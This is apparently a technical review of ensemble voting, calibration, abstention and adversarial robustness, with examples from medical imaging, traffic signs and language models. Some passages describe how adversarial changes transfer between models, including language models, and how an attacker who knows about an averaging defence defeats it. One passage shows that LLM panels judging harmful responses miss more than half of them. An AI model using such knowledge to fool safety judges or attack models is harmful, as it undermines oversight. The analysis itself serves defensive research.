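Company names are an unreliable guide to how diverse a panel of models is. On the Stanford leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. A panel that included both would in effect give one model two votes. On the questions about Colombian law, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 grouped with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and not with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is also from Anthropic.

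The ability of the members also matters. When the models in RadSaFE-200 answered without supporting material, only the mid-sized panel's vote had fewer high-risk errors than its safest member. That panel's members came from three companies, and each had a high-risk error rate of 8% or less. The mixed panel also had members from three companies, but one was Llama-3-8B, which made high-risk errors on 14% of the questions. The mixed panel's vote had more high-risk errors than either of the other two members alone. These results cover only four panels, so they illustrate the point more than they establish a rule.

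The developer can test a possible panel more directly than by comparing its members' accuracy and company names. This involves collecting realistic cases in which a wrong answer would do serious harm, recording each candidate's answers, and counting the cases on which at least two panel members give the same harmful answer. In a vote of three, these are the severe failures that voting doesn't prevent, apart from any that result from ties. Like the double-fault rate, this count also reflects the candidates' individual error rates, which a measure of agreement on wrong answers leaves out.

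The search for the safest panel has to use different cases from the final test. Thirty-four models can form 5,984 panels of three, and with only 200 questions to compare them on, the panel that looks safest will look that way partly by luck. Testing a few panels chosen in advance, as in the study by Wind and colleagues, gives a more trustworthy result but may miss the best combination.

### Questions with images

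Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so a developer can vary either one. Kozodoi and colleagues compared these options for Claude 4.5 Haiku on about 400 questions from MMMU, a benchmark whose questions each include at least one image. They rotated the images by up to three degrees and changed brightness and contrast by up to 5%.

| What varied | Answers in the vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
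| Nothing | 1 | 66.1% |
| Only the random sampling | 6 | 67.1% |
| Image | 6 | 67.6% |
| Wording | 2 | 68.1% |
| Image and wording together | 4 | 65.1% |

The researchers recommend varying only the text, but the evidence for this is weak. One percentage point is about four questions, so the best vote got only 12 more questions right than the worst. The best result came from two paraphrases, and a vote between two answers can't be expected to be more accurate than the two answers are on average. The paraphrased questions may have been easier to answer, or the result may be luck.

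Whether to vary the text or the image should also depend on where the severe errors arise. If a model misses a faint fracture in an X-ray, rephrasing the question is unlikely to help, but changing the contrast might make the fracture visible. If the model detects the fracture but misjudges its urgency, a paraphrase or a different model is more promising. Wind and colleagues note that errors can begin in reading the image, in reasoning about it or in connecting the two. Their benchmark contains only text, so it covers only the reasoning.

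A panel of vision-language models may also be less varied than it looks, because developers often build these models from existing language models. On the text questions of the Stanford leaderboard, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which accepts images, and its text-only Llama 3.1 70B chose the same option on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Some systems have one model describe the image in words, then pass the description to a panel of language models. If the description of an X-ray leaves out a fracture, every member of the panel works from the same incomplete description.

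## Calibration, disagreement and abstention

An ensemble that can't correct a severe error may still flag it, so that a person can review the case before anyone acts on the answer. This requires an uncertainty measure that is high when the answer is wrong.

### Three measures of confidence

The simplest measure is the mean probability, the members' average probability for the class they chose together. The vote share is the fraction of members that chose it. Entropy takes all the classes into account:

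H = −Σ_c p̄(c) × log p̄(c),

where p̄(c) is the mean probability of class c. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes have the same.

These measures can disagree about the same lesion, as two ensembles of five models show.

| Members' melanoma probabilities | Mean | Vote share | Entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% | 0.67 | 0 |
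| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Every member of the first ensemble is unsure, while the members of the second are sure but contradict each other. Both ensembles have the same mean prediction, and so the same entropy of the mean. They differ in the last column, which is the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy of the individual members.

A vote share measures how often the members agree, which is not the same as the probability that their answer is right. Suppose a language model understands 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions and misreads the other 10%. Each sampled answer is right 95% of the time on the questions it understands and wrong 95% of the time on those it misreads. If ten samples all agree, their answer has a 90% chance of being right. If only six of the ten agree, the chance is still about 90%, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about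 whether the model misread the question, and more samples do not settle that.

### Expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the two in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 10,000 scans.

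| Average confidence | Scans | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 620 | 62% | 2 points |
| 90% | 3,000 | 2,670 | 89% | 1 point |
| 99% | 6,000 | 5,940 | 99% | 0 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.5 percentage points, which is excellent, but the model made 60 errors at 99% confidence. Suppose that 100 of the scans in the bottom row show a tumour and that the model missed 50 of them. It was then right on only half of those 100 scans, despite its 99% confidence. A doctor who checks only the scans below 95% confidence will not see the 50 missed tumours. The ECE is the same whether the 60 errors are missed tumours or false alarms.

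Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023) point out in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration* that a model can reach the best possible expected calibration error (ECE) by always returning the overall frequency of each class. If 1% of scans show a tumour, a model that answers "no tumour, 99%" every time has an ECE of zero and misses every tumour. They also report the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which a model can minimise only by telling the classes apart. The Brier score helps little more with rare harms, since this model's score is only 0.0099.

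### Averaging calibrated members

An ensemble of well-calibrated members is usually underconfident. Its confidence is the mean probability its members assign to the winning class. This can't exceed the average of the members' own top probabilities, and it is lower whenever some members rank another class first. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. So if the ensemble is more accurate than its average member, its accuracy must be higher than its confidence.

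For example, suppose two models classify photographs, half of which show melanomas. Each model always assigns 90% probability to one class and is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of the photographs, where their average confidence is 90% but they are right 98.8% of the time. On the other 18%, averaging gives each class 50%, and choosing at random is right half the time. Overall, the ensemble is underconfident, with an average confidence of 82.8% and an accuracy of 90%.

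Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides all logits by one number T, which the developer fits on labelled validation data. A T above 1 makes the model less confident, and a T below 1 makes it more confident. In this example, both models are already calibrated, so scaling each one before averaging does nothing and the average stays underconfident. Scaling the average with a T of 0.5 raises a probability of 0.90 to 0.988 and leaves 0.50 unchanged, which corrects the ensemble exactly. Scaling after averaging also leaves the chosen class unchanged, whereas scaling the members separately can change it by altering their relative influence.

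The correction is right only where the members err independently. Suppose the two models make identical mistakes on one rare kind of lesion. When they agree on such a lesion, they are right 90% of the time, but the scaled ensemble's confidence is 98.8%. Errors there are about eight times as common as that confidence implies, and the validation data will hardly show it because the lesion is rare. Calibrating after averaging is therefore better in typical cases, but it can increase the ensemble's confidence in shared errors.

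### Calibrating with transformed inputs

Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023), in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*, combined the two steps slightly differently. They fitted standard calibration methods, including temperature scaling, on ordinary validation images. At test time they averaged the logits over the original image and four altered copies, then applied the calibration fitted for single images. They tested nine networks on two collections of small photographs and on telling melanomas from moles.

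On skin images from the same sources as the training data, averaging predictions over altered copies of each image raised accuracy from 85.1% to 86.9% with temperature scaling and improved the Brier score from 0.212 to 0.193. The expected calibration error got slightly worse, rising from 2.7% to 3.3%, as it did with the three other calibration methods. These changes are smaller than the spread between networks, so they may be due to chance, or they may come from applying a correction for single images to averages, which tend to need a different one. Hekler and colleagues designed the method mainly for images unlike the training data, such as lesions photographed at other hospitals, and report that it consistently improved calibration on such images.

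Conde and colleagues required that altered copies of an image never change the predicted class. Their method mixes the original prediction with a weighted combination of predictions on the copies. If the mixture favours a different class, the program reduces the weight of the copies in steps of 0.01 until the original class wins again. The weights come from 1,000 validation images, with one weight per type of transformation in the simpler version and one per type and class in the other. The researchers report better calibration than several standard methods in most of their tests, on everyday and aerial photographs.

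With this design, the altered copies of an image can change the program's confidence but not its answer. They can't correct a wrong answer, but they can lower the confidence enough to flag it. Suppose the original photograph gives "benign" a probability of 0.80 and the altered copies together give it 0.30. The program can give the copies a weight of at most 0.59 before the answer changes, which lowers the final confidence to about 0.505. A system that refers doubtful cases to a doctor would refer this one, but a system that acts on every answer would gain nothing from the lower confidence.

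Both methods assume that the network performs well on the altered images. When it does not, as in Medeiros's tests on small medical images, averaging introduces errors that a calibration fitted on ordinary images would not correct.

### Disagreement as a sign of error

A system can choose which cases a person should check if its confidence scores rank wrong answers below right ones, even if those scores aren't accurate probabilities. In *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020) treated mirrored, shifted, enlarged and recoloured copies of an image as substitutes for other photographs of the same scene. They used the average probability of the chosen class across the copies as the confidence score. The method requires no training or access to the network's internals. They reported better error detection than the best earlier methods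 on five image collections.

Researchers can judge a measure of confidence by its risk–coverage curve. The program accepts answers from most to least confident, and the curve plots the share of errors among the accepted answers against the share of cases accepted. If the measure is good, the curve stays near zero until few cases are left to accept.

A change in the answer itself between views would be a more direct sign of doubt. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested whether such changes add anything to the network's ordinary confidence on the original image. They applied six mild alterations: a two-degree rotation, slight changes in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and image compression. Their consistency score gives equal weight to label stability, which is the share of alterations that leave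 the answer unchanged, and to how little the top probability moves.

They ran 201 evaluations on four image datasets: two of everyday objects, one of landscapes and buildings, and OCTMNIST, which contains retinal scans. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

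| Networks | Ordinary confidence | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, only the last layer trained on the task | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, trained the same way | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Convolutional, fully trained on the task | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed designs | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles that share all but the last layer | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

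Ordinary confidence was better than the consistency score in every row, and it needs one run of the network instead of seven. The difference was largest among answers with at least 90% confidence, where severe errors do the most damage. Each evaluation had about 600 such answers, including about 15 errors. On these, label stability scored 0.508, which is no better than guessing, while the margin (the difference between the two highest logits on the original image) scored 0.773.

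Kalita and Singh explain the result with an inequality. For the answer to change, the runner-up must overtake the winner, so the winner's fall and the runner-up's rise must together make up the margin γ. If Δ is the vector of changes in all the logits, its length must satisfy

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖.

The √2 applies when the two logits move by equal amounts in opposite directions, which is the shortest move that closes the gap. Whether an answer changes therefore depends on the margin and on how far the alteration moves the logits. The margin is already known from the original image, so changes of answer can add information only if the logits move further for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin.

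One test sorted images into ten groups by margin and compared right and wrong predictions within each group. How far the prediction moved separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above guessing. So on ordinary images, a changed answer gives little information beyond the fact that the margin was small.

Averaging confidence over views did better than counting how often the answer changed. For the fully trained networks, mean confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies scored 0.939, against 0.920 for ordinary confidence. For the thirteen mixed designs, both scored 0.865, while the share of views that agreed on the answer scored 0.742. This supports Bahat and Shakhnarovich's choice, though the gain over ordinary confidence was modest and did not appear in the mixed designs.

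The two exceptions were added noise and deliberate attacks, both of which distorted the confidence itself. On pictures with heavy noise, the networks were much too confident, and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most useful alteration because it removes part of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Combining consistency with confidence gained 0.13 on noisy pictures when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on labelled examples of the same noise, but 0.002 when they fitted it on other kinds of damage, such as blur and bad weather. To get the larger gain, a developer would therefore have to know in advance what kind of damage to expect.

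The members of each ensemble in this study shared every layer except the last, which limited how much they could disagree. The results are therefore much more informative about augmented views passed through one network than about disagreement between separately trained networks.

### Requiring a larger majority

Abstention means giving no automatic answer and passing the case to a person or a fallback. An ensemble can abstain whenever fewer than k of its n members agree. *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this rule for repeated samples from a language model and describes each question by two numbers. Bewilderment, η, is the share of samples spread over miscellaneous wrong answers. Deceptiveness, δ, is the share of the remaining samples that choose the single most tempting wrong answer. A sample is right with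 probability (1 − η)(1 − δ) and gives the tempting answer with probability (1 − η)δ.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 questions, 8,000 are easy (η = 0.05, δ = 0), 1,500 are bewildering (η = 0.5, δ = 0) and 500 are deceptive (η = 0, δ = 0.9). We assume that no two scattered wrong answers to a question are the same.

| Rule | Right answers | Wrong answers | Referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 8,400 | 1,600 | 0 |
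| At least 3 of 5 agree | 8,745 | 496 | 759 |
| At least 4 of 5 agree | 8,101 | 459 | 1,440 |
| All 5 agree | 6,237 | 295 | 3,468 |

The first vote removes all the errors on easy and bewildering questions. The remaining wrong answers all come from the deceptive questions, and stricter rules remove them slowly. Going from three votes to five prevents 201 wrong answers but refers 2,709 more cases, or more than 13 for each error prevented.

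Reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer gets 2% of the additional cases wrong, that adds 54 errors and the net reduction is 147. At an error rate of 7.4% the reduction disappears, and a reviewer whose workload has more than quadrupled may well become less careful. The severe-error rate should therefore include cases decided by a person as well as automatic answers. Otherwise, referring difficult cases to a person would lower the rate even if that person did no better than the system.

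Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues prove that raising the threshold never increases the number of right answers. It can increase the share of given answers that are right, which they call trust. They also prove that if δ is above one half and the threshold is lenient, the vote converges on the tempting answer as the number of samples grows. Unanimity doesn't help on a deceptive question. With δ at 0.6, five samples are 7.6 times as likely to agree on the tempting answer as on the right one.

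The rule was tested with Llama 3 70B on arithmetic and with the smaller Llama 3 8B on 500 reports from heart operations. In the reports, the model had to find the ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) and the severity of two valve defects.

| Task | Trust with the loosest rule | Trust with the strictest rules |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 61% | 88% |
| Sums with several operations | 48% | 65% |
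| Ejection fraction | 94% | 98% |
| Narrowed mitral valve | 85% | 94% |
| Leaking mitral valve | 70% | 93% |

The gain for the leaking valve is large, and the study describes the loss of answered questions as relatively modest. But even under the strictest rules, a third of the accepted answers to the longer sums were wrong, so the samples often agreed on the same mistake. The model had to answer these sums without showing its work, which current systems seldom have to do. The study did not rate the remaining errors in the heart reports for harm, so recording a severe leak as absent counts the same as confusing two neighbouring grades.

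### Turning errors into rejections

Engineers of safety-critical systems approach abstention by asking what the rest of the system does when a classifier gives no answer. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, argue that a classifier inside such a system need not always be right, provided that other components catch and reject most of its errors. A car that can't read a traffic sign can use map data or alert the driver. A train can treat a missing answer as a fault and stop. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers need a way for it to keep flying without the answer.

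One study describes nine designs for classifiers that can withhold an answer. One design checks the input for anomalies before the classifier runs, another checks the output, and a third checks whether the computation took an unusual amount of time. Others combine several classifiers by voting, by weighted voting or by training another model to combine their outputs. Recovery blocks run classifiers one after another until one gives a confident answer, much like Ammann and Knight's retry blocks but with a different model at each attempt. In experiments on tabular data and images, the designs could reject most misclassifications. Recovery blocks suited systems that need the highest accuracy, while input checks suited systems that can tolerate more missing answers.

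Two of the measures used by Khokhar and colleagues describe the trade-off between catching errors and rejecting correct predictions. One is the share of errors that the system rejects, and the other is the share of rejections that are errors. Suppose a classifier makes 300 errors in 10,000 cases, and a checking component rejects 800 cases, of which 240 are errors. The component has caught 80% of the errors, and 30% of its rejections are errors. But if 30 of the 300 errors are severe, all 30 may be among the 60 it missed. They note that failures differ in their impact, but neither measure reflects this, so a developer should also calculate the share of severe errors that the system rejects.

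### Risk levels from the number of votes

A vote count can also sort cases into more than two groups. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) had three small language models judge whether another model's response was harmful. Two or three votes for "harmful" marked the response as high-risk, with three votes as the highest level. The researchers tested all 20 possible panels of three from a pool of six judges, using five models' responses to 5,000 prompts. The share of harmful responses rose with each additional vote, and the most important step was from one vote to two.

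The table compares the mixed panels with three copies of a single judge, Llama 3.1 8B. It shows the share of harmful responses that a majority caught and the share of harmless responses that a majority flagged. For the mixed panels, each figure is the median over all 20.

| Responses from | Caught, mixed judges | Caught, one judge three times | False alarms, mixed judges | False alarms, one judge three times |
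|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

In every row, the panel that caught more harmful responses also raised more false alarms. Mixing the judges mainly traded one kind of error for the other, which is hard to call a general improvement. The typical mixed panel missed more than half of the harmful responses from four of the five models. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the method for sorting responses by risk, not as a complete safeguard.

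The reference labels came from a larger language model. A second model agreed with it on 99 of 100 responses, but only nine of those were harmful by the first model's labels, so the check covers very few of the cases that matter. The risk levels rank responses by how likely they are to be harmful, not by how much harm they would do. A mildly rude reply that all three judges flag as harmful would rank above instructions for making a poison that only one judge flags.

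### Sets of possible answers

A system can also handle uncertainty by giving several possible answers. Conformal prediction chooses the size of a set of answers so that the set contains the right one at a stated rate, such as 95% of the time. It first scores each class, commonly by adding up the probabilities of all classes from the most likely down to that class. If a model gives a lesion probabilities of 0.70 for mole, 0.20 for a harmless keratosis, 0.07 for melanoma and 0.03 for anything else, the scores are 0.70, 0.90, 0.97 and 1.00.

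The program then calculates the score of the true class on n labelled calibration images and sorts these scores. For a 95% guarantee, the threshold is the score in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. The set for a new image contains every class that scores below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the set for the lesion contains mole and keratosis, and with 0.98 it also contains melanoma. As long as new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the guarantee holds even for a poor model, though the sets will be larger.

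Conformal prediction sets can become too large to use. At 99% coverage, even a method designed to produce small sets gave a tenth of ImageNet pictures more than 100 possible labels. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* replaces the model's probabilities with a weighted average over altered copies of the image, which tends to raise the probability of the true class when it ranks low. The method learns the weights from a fifth of the labelled data and sets the threshold with the rest. Using the same images for both could make scores on the calibration images better than those on new images, which would invalidate the coverage guarantee. With the wider of two lists of transformations, sets became significantly smaller in 16 of 18 comparisons and stayed about the same in the other two. For the classes with the largest sets, they shrank by up to 30% with no loss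 of coverage.

Shorter lists make a reviewer's work easier, but the coverage guarantee is an average over all cases. If 100 of 10,000 scans show a tumour, a method with 99% coverage may leave the right answer out of 100 lists, and those could be the lists for the 100 scans with tumours. A developer can guarantee coverage for tumours by calculating a separate threshold for each class. A 99% guarantee then requires at least 99 calibration scans with tumours, which may not exist for a rare disease. With fewer scans, the formula for the threshold gives a rank higher than the number of calibration scores.

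Kalita and Singh use the same technique to guarantee that an answer is stable. They estimate from unlabelled images how far their six alterations can move the logits, and they certify a new image if its margin is larger than that. At the 5% level they certified 23% of images, and 98.9% of the certified answers were right, compared with 82.6% of the others. The certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change, so a certified answer can still be wrong.

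### Errors without disagreement

All these methods miss synchronized failures, in which the members give the same wrong answer and leave no disagreement to detect. About a third of the errors that Wind and colleagues' radiology panels made without supporting material were unanimous. Requiring unanimity would have stopped only the other two thirds.

Altered views of a single image can also agree on a wrong answer. On the retinal scans, Kalita and Singh found networks that were wrong on more than a third of the images but kept their answer under about nine in ten alterations. One cause was class imbalance in the training data. Only 8% of the training scans showed drusen, deposits under the retina that can be an early sign of disease, compared with a quarter of the test scans. One network recognised 12% of the scans with drusen, and its wrong answers on the rest were as stable as any of its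 answers.

Removing 98% of the birds and cats from a collection of everyday photographs before training reproduced the effect. The network then recognised 9% of the birds and cats in the test, yet its answers for them stayed the same under 82% of the alterations. For the retinal scans, adjusting the probabilities to the true frequency of each class raised the average share of drusen cases recognised from 14% to 53%. That correction used information about how common the disease was among the patients tested, which more views of a scan could not have provided.

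## Voting on inputs altered by an attacker

The networks in the retinal study gave stable wrong answers on scans that nobody had tampered with, whereas an attacker searches for inputs that produce wrong answers. Suppose a classifier misreads a photograph of a stop sign under only one in a million slight changes to its pixels. If the changes come from dust or poor light, the error will almost never happen, but an attacker who finds one of the harmful changes can cause it every time.

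A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence of safety under attack. The relevant measure is the share of inputs for which any harmful change exists, however rare that change is. Attackers can also aim for the most dangerous misclassification. In Gao and colleagues' traffic-sign tests, one attack raised the number of severe errors made by the majority vote from 16 to 338.

### Changes that transfer between models

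An attacker can attack an ensemble without access to any of its members. Networks trained on similar pictures tend to rely on similar patterns, so a change that hides a pattern from one network often hides it from others. The attacker can train a substitute network, find changes that fool it, and send the altered pictures to the real system.

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked image classifiers this way. Their altered pictures lowered the substitute's accuracy to nearly zero. The accuracy of another network, which the attack had not used, fell from 78.8% to 12.4% on paintings and from 95.0% to 59.3% on photographs. Attacks on language models can transfer too. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports success rates of up to 62.6% when attacks made for one open model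 were tried on another.

An attacker can exploit transfer to make ensemble members err together. Two members that seldom fail together on ordinary inputs may still fail together on most altered ones, so error correlation measured on ordinary test data can be far lower than the correlation under attack.

### Averaging views under attack

Koziak and Guo's defence, SAFER, averages predictions over several views. It is added to test-time adaptation, in which the model changes as new pictures arrive. These changes make attacks more damaging, because an altered picture can spoil later updates as well as its own prediction.

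For each picture, SAFER makes four randomly altered views and keeps the input itself as a fifth. Every altered view includes blurring or another filter that removes fine detail, because the attacker's changes are mostly fine detail. SAFER then compares the network's internal features across the views, drops the view whose features differ most from the others, and gives more weight to the views whose features are most alike. If the picture has been attacked, the dropped view should usually be the input itself.

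The table shows accuracy on PACS, a collection of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, when the attacker alters none, half or all of the pictures. Every row uses the adaptation method Tent.

| Defence | None altered | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| Blurring the picture | 85.1% | 58.5% | 37.6% |
| JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
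| Plain average over the views | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

JPEG compression, which needs only one run of the network, came within a point of the plain average over five views. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from removing the attacker's fine detail rather than from combining several answers. SAFER also weights views and drops some of them, which added another three points. On OfficeHome, a different collection, SAFER lowered Tent's accuracy on unaltered pictures by four to five points in three of the four groups.

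The average accuracy on PACS of a network trained on attacked pictures, without any views or adaptation, fell only from 58.1% to 57.8% when the attacker altered every picture. However, it started more than 20 points below that of the undefended networks.

#### An attacker who knows about the average

In these tests, the attacker changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 255, in 20 steps, and worked only with the substitute network. Koziak and Guo also tried AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, and SAFER's accuracy on the paintings was 73.3%, compared with 73.1% under the original attack. When they doubled the permitted change to 16, accuracy stayed above 65%.

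None of these attacks was designed with the defence in mind. But the average prediction over several views is a function of the input, so an attacker who knows about the defence can look for changes that make that average wrong, rather than a single prediction. Random views make the search harder because the output differs from run to run, but the attacker can estimate the typical output by trying many random views.

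Koziak and Guo tested such an attacker on the paintings. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 18% when the attacker used one random set of views at each step, and to about 6% or 7% when it used eight. The undefended system scored 1% to 2%. SAFER and a plain average did about equally badly, so the weakness comes from relying on random views, not from how SAFER weights them. The paper gives a starting accuracy of 80% to 84% for this test, which matches the results on unaltered paintings. The 73% that SAFER reached under transferred attacks is the fairer starting point, and the attacker using eight sets still reduced that by about nine tenths.

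Koziak and Guo claim protection only against attackers who work with a substitute model. That assumption may be realistic for some systems, but a developer who tests only such attacks cannot tell whether a defence works because it is strong or only because the attacker is unfamiliar with it.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to copies of the input and takes a hard vote among the model's predictions for them. A proof guarantees that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the vote, whatever the attacker knows about the model. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) improved earlier versions of this proof and gave the largest guarantee possible without further knowledge of the classifier.

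1. Choose a noise level σ. To make a noisy copy, add to every colour value a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most common class.
3. Classify a much larger number of new copies, such as 100,000, and count how many fall into that class.
4. From this count, calculate a lower bound p_A on the probability that a noisy copy falls into the class. Cohen and colleagues used a bound that holds with 99.9% confidence.
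5. If p_A is above one half, return the class and a radius. Otherwise abstain.

If p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other class, the radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The program simply sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which shortens the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose the noise level is 0.5 and about 99,100 of 100,000 copies fall into the same class. The lower bound is then about 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. No change smaller than this can alter the result of the vote over all possible noise.

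The radius is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, with each value scaled from 0 to 1. According to Cohen and colleagues, a distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. A distance of 1.16 spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels changes each colour value by less than one level. The added noise is much larger, with a typical distance of about 194.

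The proof works because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, so most of the possible copies remain about as likely as before. In the worst case, a change of distance d lowers the top class's probability to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ ).

In the example, the top class keeps at least 91% of the vote at a distance of 0.5 and 63% at a distance of 1.0. At 1.16 its share could drop to one half, so the guarantee ends there.

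More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share but makes pictures harder to recognise, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy pictures. For the same reason, ordinary test-time augmentation works better with transformations that appear in the training data.

The number of copies also limits the radius. At a noise level of 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius that can be certified is about 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.91 with 100,000, even if every copy falls into the same class. In 2019, certifying one picture from ImageNet with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. Classifying one with 100 copies, without calculating a radius, took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of the pictures.

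An attacker can also exploit abstention. A change slightly smaller than the radius may bring the vote close to a tie, and the program will then often abstain. It doesn't return a wrong class, but a car that relies on the answer still needs a safe fallback.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the program classifies correctly and certifies for at least a given radius. Cohen and colleagues first reported modest certified accuracies on ImageNet, 49% for a radius of 0.5 and 12% for a radius of 3.0.

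Much of the later progress came from cleaning each noisy copy before classifying it. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier then classifies the cleaned picture. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the diffusion model misjudges some of the noise and so produces pictures unlike those the classifier has seen. They trained the classifier on especially bad examples of such pictures. DensePure is an earlier method of the same type, and its figures in the next table come from a comparison in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026).

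| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | DensePure, 2022 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | not given | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 67% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 42% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | not given | 29% |

Certified accuracy has roughly doubled at the larger radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the best results so far, but they tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the margin of error at a radius of 1.0 is about nine percentage points. That is too wide to tell from the table whether their method or DensePure is better. DensePure is also slow. In the same comparison, it took about 36 minutes per picture, while plain smoothing took three.

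Results on medical images are in a similar range. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 61.9% on chest X-rays at a radius of 0.5 and 41.4% at a radius of 1.0, with more noise for the larger radius.

Adding votes within these methods has mixed effects. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. Its explanation is that voting strengthens the right answer on easy pictures, which the system usually gets right.

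#### Cheaper certificates

A hospital or a car cannot run a network thousands of times for every picture. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the runs with a quick check, such as whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They use unlabelled pictures to set the threshold so that, on average, the check wrongly approves no more than a chosen share of inputs. At a radius of 0.14, their method certified 56% of ImageNet pictures with 51 runs each, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 2,000 runs each.

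The quick check gives a weaker guarantee because it limits the chance of a false certificate only on average over all pictures, whereas ordinary smoothing limits it for each picture. Zargarbashi and colleagues set the limit at 5%. Because the limit is an average, the wrongly approved answers could all be on scans with tumours, as with the average coverage of conformal prediction.

### What a certificate leaves out

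Like the stability certificates of Kalita and Singh, these certificates can apply to a wrong answer. In the test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of the pictures, but only 56% were both certified and correctly classified. The remaining 14%, about a fifth of the certified pictures, were certified but misclassified.

The extreme case is the model from the previous section that answers "no tumour" for every scan. No attacker can change its answer, so the program could certify it at any radius the number of copies allows, and its certified accuracy would be 99%. Training can push networks toward this behaviour. In *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) added noise and attacked pictures to training at the same time, and one network ended up predicting only from how common each class was. Training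 in two stages solved the problem.

Distance is also a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. Rotating a photograph by two degrees does not change what it shows, but usually moves it far outside a radius of 1.16. Changing 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels each stays within that radius, yet may erase a faint tumour from a scan. A certificate that covers this change guarantees the same answer with and without the tumour, so the answer must be wrong for one of the two scans.

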